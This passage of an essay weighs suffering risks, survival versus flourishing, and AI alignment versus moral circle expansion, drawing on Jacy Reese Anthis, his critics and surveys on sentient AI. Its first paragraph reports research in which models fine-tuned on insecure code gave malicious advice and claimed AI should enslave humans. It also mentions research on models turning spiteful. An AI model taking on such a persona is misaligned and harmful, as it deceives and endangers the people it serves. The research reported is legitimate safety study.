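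In one study from the persona work, Jan Betley and colleagues, including the center's Niels Warncke, trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. The models then gave misaligned answers in up to half of cases, including malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. So developers could create a malicious persona by accident, though a model that produces cruel answers in a test is very different from one that would keep pursuing suffering if it had the power. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) also describes unpublished research on whether models become spiteful after training on games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

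### Where Anthis and the center part ways

Tomasik, Daniel and Vinding all gave Anthis feedback on the 2018 essay, which draws on Tomasik's writing about spreading values and about whether evolution will shape the far future. The center does some of the cooperation research he hoped to learn more from.

He disagrees with them about how much should depend on value theory. He thinks suffering-focused groups have argued against increasing the population mainly on the grounds that creating happy beings may not be good. He considers this argument important but thinks it covers only a small part of the evidence. He acknowledges that some of those he criticises would disagree with this description.

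Sotala and Gloor (2017), writing for the Foundational Research Institute, argued that s-risks are about as severe and as probable as extinction risks, and that people with many different values have an interest in preventing them. DiGiovanni adds that few people work on s-risks, so some of the best opportunities may still be available, and that avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than achieving a utopia. But he concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Anthis's description fits the case against a larger population better than the case for preventing s-risks.

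DiGiovanni also argues that people who are unsure about ethics should favour reducing s-risks, since most moral views condemn severe suffering. This argument won't persuade Anthis, who gives no weight to moral uncertainty. But he can reach the same conclusion from his own calculation. At the illustrative ratio of 10, preventing 1% of the energy from being used to produce suffering is worth as much as devoting another 10% to happiness.

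They could stop agreeing if the facts were different. If it became clear that bliss takes no more energy to produce than agony, and that whoever controls the future will mostly choose bliss, Anthis should expect a very good future and care much more about survival. Someone who gives extreme suffering lexical priority would have no reason to change their mind as long as some such suffering remained. The center, which says only that happiness can't easily outweigh such suffering, would fall somewhere between these positions.

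## Whether to put survival, AI alignment or moral circle expansion first

If the expected value of the future is close to zero, preventing extinction adds little, but the value of turning a bad future into a good one is unchanged. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, the future has a 45% chance of being worth +100, a 15% chance of being worth 0 and a 40% chance of being worth −100. Survival is then worth +5 on average. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.05 to the expected value of the future (0.01 × 5). Raising the chance of +100 given survival by one percentage point, and lowering the chance of −100 by the same amount, adds 1.6 (0.8 × 0.01 × 200).

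If humanity survives, an optimist might see an 85% chance of a future worth +100, a 10% chance of one worth 0 and a 5% chance of one worth −100, which gives survival an expected value of +80. A pessimist might think −100 slightly more likely than +100 and arrive at an expected value of −5.

| Average value if humanity survives | Gain from one more point of survival | Gain from moving one point from −100 to +100 |
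|---|---|---|
| +80 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| +5 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| −5 | −0.05 | 1.6 |

The table doesn't show the resources each point takes. At +80, working on survival is better if a point of survival takes less than half the resources of a point of quality. At +5, it would have to take less than 1/32 of the resources. The optimist also has only five points of terrible futures left to improve. Once those are improved, the best remaining option for quality is to move a point from 0 to +100, which gains 0.8, while a point of survival by then gains 0.9.

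The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, used a similar calculation in *Better Futures*, a 2025 series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse. In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) approximate the value of the future by multiplying "Surviving", the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, by "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss. They conclude that the two deserve comparable priority. The series' opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem but probably harder to make progress on.

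Flourishing can be a larger problem than survival because it has more room to improve. If the chance of extinction is 20% and surviving futures are worth +5 on average, eliminating the risk of extinction would add 1 (0.2 × 5), while making every surviving future worth +100 would add 76 (0.8 × 95).

Anthis had reached a similar position for a different reason. In his launch post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (Forethought), MacAskill predicts that if we survive, we will probably get only a small fraction of the value we could have had. Anthis expects very good and very bad possibilities to roughly cancel out. Someone could therefore accept MacAskill's argument while thinking dystopias very unlikely. They share some concerns, and MacAskill's *Better Futures* includes sections on AI rights and the governance of space.

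### Surviving now and deciding later

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, has argued that even someone who suspects the future will be bad may want civilisation to survive. Later generations will have more time to study whether civilisation should grow, stay the same size or shrink, so we could leave the decision to them. This argument relies on option value, the benefit of keeping choices open until more is known.

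One argument for putting survival first is that it keeps options open, which Anthis called circular in 2018. Survival keeps bad options open as well as good ones, so it helps only if later generations work out what is good and then do it, which pessimists doubt. He also thinks the choice may not stay open, because nobody can end a civilisation once it has spread across many star systems.

He grants that option value would matter in two cases. If most of the extinction risk falls in the next few years, today's altruists may still be around afterwards to influence the decision. If the danger came from aliens or evolutionary pressures, people could decide wisely even though the future looked bad. He also accepts that a surviving civilisation has more possible futures than an extinct one.

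A reader of Anthis's 2022 essay replied that later generations will know more than we do. The reader argued that Anthis can dismiss option value only if he shows that we can decide at least as well now as anyone ever will. But Anthis mainly doubts that later generations will care enough, or have enough control, to use what they know.

Calling the option value argument circular is too strong, though. Suppose a future worth +100 and one worth −100 are equally likely, and there is a one in ten chance that people in the bad future would recognise their mistake and promptly end that future. The expected value rises from 0 to +5, provided that nobody ends the good future by mistake. So the argument works as long as there is some chance that people will correct a disaster. That chance is probably lowest in the worst futures, where those with the power to stop the suffering may benefit from it. Option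 value is a reason to favour survival, but probably a modest one.

In 2022 Anthis recommended "cautious longtermism", which means making sure our future would be worth living in before we settle the universe. A civilisation that hasn't spread yet can still change course, but only if the people who wait use the time well.

### Comparing alignment with moral circle expansion

In 2018 Anthis compared moral circle expansion with AI alignment, by which he meant making an advanced AI behave as its designers want. He chose alignment for the comparison because it was probably the most popular way of reducing extinction risk among effective altruists. But achieving one of these goals might not achieve the other. An unaligned AI might kill everyone and then create sentient workers, and an aligned one might serve designers who don't care about such workers.

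Anthis found little difference in scale between these causes. Preventing extinction can at best move the value of the future from 0 to +100, whereas a wider moral circle could in principle move it from −100 to +100. The second range is only twice as large, and people comparing causes often find differences of ten or a thousand times. Alignment might also have the wider range if an unaligned AI would cause vast suffering.

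Alignment may not reduce suffering. Anthis cited an analysis by Brian Tomasik which weakly suggested that an aligned AI would lead to more suffering in expectation than an unaligned one. An unaligned AI with no interest in minds might create only the workers it needed, while people might use an aligned AI to fill the galaxy with minds for many other purposes. As of 2022, Anthis thought the comparison remained extremely unclear. Tomasik counted only suffering, so someone who gives happiness equal weight could accept his analysis and still prefer the aligned AI.

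Anthis rated alignment slightly higher on tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would bring. He guessed that technical research is generally easier than changing society, and he called this the best argument against his own position. Alignment researchers also had a better track record, while the Sentience Institute was a year old and had finished about four projects, including studies of the British antislavery movement and of nuclear power. He noted that small groups have sometimes started revolutions with little money while technology companies spent fortunes without results, but he didn't put much weight on that.

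Anthis chose moral circle expansion mainly because it was neglected. He knew of only one organisation in effective altruism explicitly devoted to it, his own, while several worked on alignment. In 2016, Animal Charity Evaluators and its top-rated charities had budgets totalling about $7.5 million, compared with $6.6 million for alignment, but that $7.5 million was mostly for ordinary farmed-animal work, which funders may have supported without considering the far future.

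He also expected the gap to last, because people have a selfish reason to pay for alignment: an AI that kills everyone would kill its makers too. They have less selfish reason to stop an AI from mistreating asteroid miners, since they might benefit greatly from the mining.

Both fields have grown since then, and the leading AI companies now have their own alignment teams. On moral circle expansion, *Digital Minds in 2025* reports that the foundation Good Ventures appeared newly open to funding work on digital minds, and that Anthropic planned to take on some research fellows to study the welfare of its models. The Astera Institute plans to spend over $600 million in a decade on studying how brains produce conscious experience and intelligence. Most of that money will pay for neuroscience, which may help people recognise a sentient machine but won't necessarily make them care about it. More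 than one organisation now works on moral circle expansion, but it is probably still more neglected than alignment.

Anthis argues against leaving values until after someone has built a safe AI, as some people would. By then it may be too late because of value lock-in, the point after which a civilisation's values become very hard to change. Designers might fix an AI's values permanently, or settlers might leave in ships too fast for later moral ideas to catch up with them. He also argues that if advanced AI arrives soon, partial progress on values could still help, while partly solving alignment might not. But short timelines are also a problem for his strategy, since changing a whole society's attitudes can take generations.

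### Would a wider circle change what AI does?

Gregory Lewis gave the Sentience Institute $1,000 on condition that Anthis publish the 2018 essay, and explained why it hadn't persuaded him. He thought the designers' moral circle would rarely determine the outcome. An AI might learn better values than those of designers who care only about humans, while designers who care about every sentient being might be selfish or careless in other ways, or an arms race might force them to cut corners. Lewis compared the opposite view to "AI immaculate conception", the idea that only people free of moral error could create a good AI.

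He also doubted that farmed-animal campaigns were the right way to prevent AI dystopias. He suggested that if AI designers' attitudes matter most, a petting zoo at the AI company DeepMind might do more good than abolishing factory farming. Anthis expected a petting zoo to cause a backlash, and thought it would be hard to move AI researchers far from the views of the people around them. He preferred farmed-animal work because factory farming resembles the futures he fears, with vast numbers of sentient beings whom most of society ignores. He and his colleagues had considered founding the institute to focus on digital sentience, but decided that a new charity would struggle to get attention.

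Lewis made the stronger case in this exchange. Anthis found the argument that advocates should concentrate on the people who will shape AI fairly compelling, though he still thought the institute should focus on farmed animals for at least the next year or two. The institute now focuses on digital minds, according to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026), although it still runs a survey about animals and food.

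Lewis's other objection depends on whether an AI would widen its own concern. Under one proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. If such reflection leads to concern for all sentient beings, nobody needs to campaign for it first. Anthis doubts that it reliably does, because the result may depend heavily on the values people start with. One reader answered that a process which ends with a narrow circle is seriously flawed, and that people could work on fixing the flaw instead. Lukas Gloor pointed out, and Anthis agreed, that the more a designer builds in a particular answer, the more the process may override what some people actually value.

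Another reader gave a more concrete reason for concern. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell proposed building AI to satisfy human preferences. Animals, and presumably digital minds, would then count only as far as people care about them, so public attitudes would matter a great deal.

In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued that changing society's long-term values would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. Anthis and Paez summarise part of his reasoning as being that values change on reflection and that campaigns for competing values may cancel out. Anthis replies that few people are attached to having a small moral circle. When he describes his work, nobody tells him they like to keep theirs small. He admits he would meet more resistance over insects or simple computer programs.

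This reply creates a problem for Anthis. If people readily agree to widen their moral circle, reflection might widen it without advocacy. If they resist, advocacy becomes the kind of contest Christiano warned about. Anthis therefore has to assume that people would agree if someone raised the subject but would otherwise never think of it. That is plausible for digital minds, which most people have had little reason to think about.

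Magnus Vinding has warned that expanding the moral circle could increase suffering. People who care about wild animals usually want to preserve their habitats, however much the animals suffer there. People who care about digital minds might want to create as many happy ones as possible and accept that some will be miserable. Caring about more beings would also give an enemy more potential victims to threaten. Vinding therefore wants advocates to promote concern for suffering along with concern for more beings.

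Anthis and Paez discuss over-expansion, by which they mean giving resources to beings who don't deserve moral consideration. They answer that societies have far more often excluded beings who mattered than included beings who didn't. That doesn't answer Vinding, who worries about miserable digital minds that would deserve moral consideration. Anthis doesn't hold a suffering-focused view, so he can reply that enough happy minds make up for some unhappy ones. But if suffering takes as few resources to produce as he believes, he has good reason to share Vinding's worry.

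### Does concern spread from one group to another?

The case for starting with farmed animals relies on spillover, meaning that concern for one group leads to concern for others. Anthis and Paez support this idea partly with historical examples. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill opposed slavery and argued for women's equality and the moral consideration of animals. William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the British slave trade, helped to found what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals.

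These examples show that the same people often supported several causes, perhaps because they were unusually compassionate. Growing wealth might also have made everyone more generous. Anthis and Paez respond that the slave trade was still highly profitable shortly before Britain abolished it in 1807, so moral campaigning seems to have mattered more than economics. This is good evidence that campaigns can succeed against financial interests, but much weaker evidence that ending the slave trade made people kinder to animals, and factory farming came later.

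Their psychological evidence has a similar weakness. People who favour hierarchies between social groups tend to show more prejudice against other races and more disregard for animals. Belief in a sharp divide between humans and animals also predicts racial prejudice, in children and adults. But these are mostly correlations between attitudes. To show spillover, researchers would have to increase people's concern for one group and check whether their concern for another rises. The Sentience Institute is now studying spillover in people's interactions with robots in Japan, according to Pauketat.

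The institute's best evidence about current attitudes comes from its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, which began in 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports about 3,500 responses by American adults in 2021 and 2023. Moral concern for AI was higher than the researchers had predicted in advance, and it then rose further. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 38% supported legal rights for them.

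Support for banning the development of sentient AI also rose, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024, excluding people with no opinion. The latest figure comes from 1,099 adults recruited to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants, and found only 57% support for a ban. The Prolific sample also expressed less moral concern for AI, and demographic differences explained only about 4% of that gap. Studies that rely on Prolific may therefore underestimate the public's concern.

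People could support a ban because they fear that AIs will suffer, or because they fear AIs and don't care about AI suffering. So we can't infer from the 66% figure how people would treat sentient AIs if companies built them anyway. A ban would prevent digital suffering without anyone's moral circle having to grow, but it would also prevent digital happiness.

Expressing respect for sentient AIs is also easy for people who don't think any exist, and only 17% of the census-matched sample thought some already do. The treatment of farmed animals better shows how people behave when acting on their concern means giving something up. Anthis and Paez cite a survey in which about 87% of American adults agreed that farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort roughly as well as humans. Yet about 99% of farmed animals in the country live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves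 vegetarian has stayed at around 5–6% since 1999.
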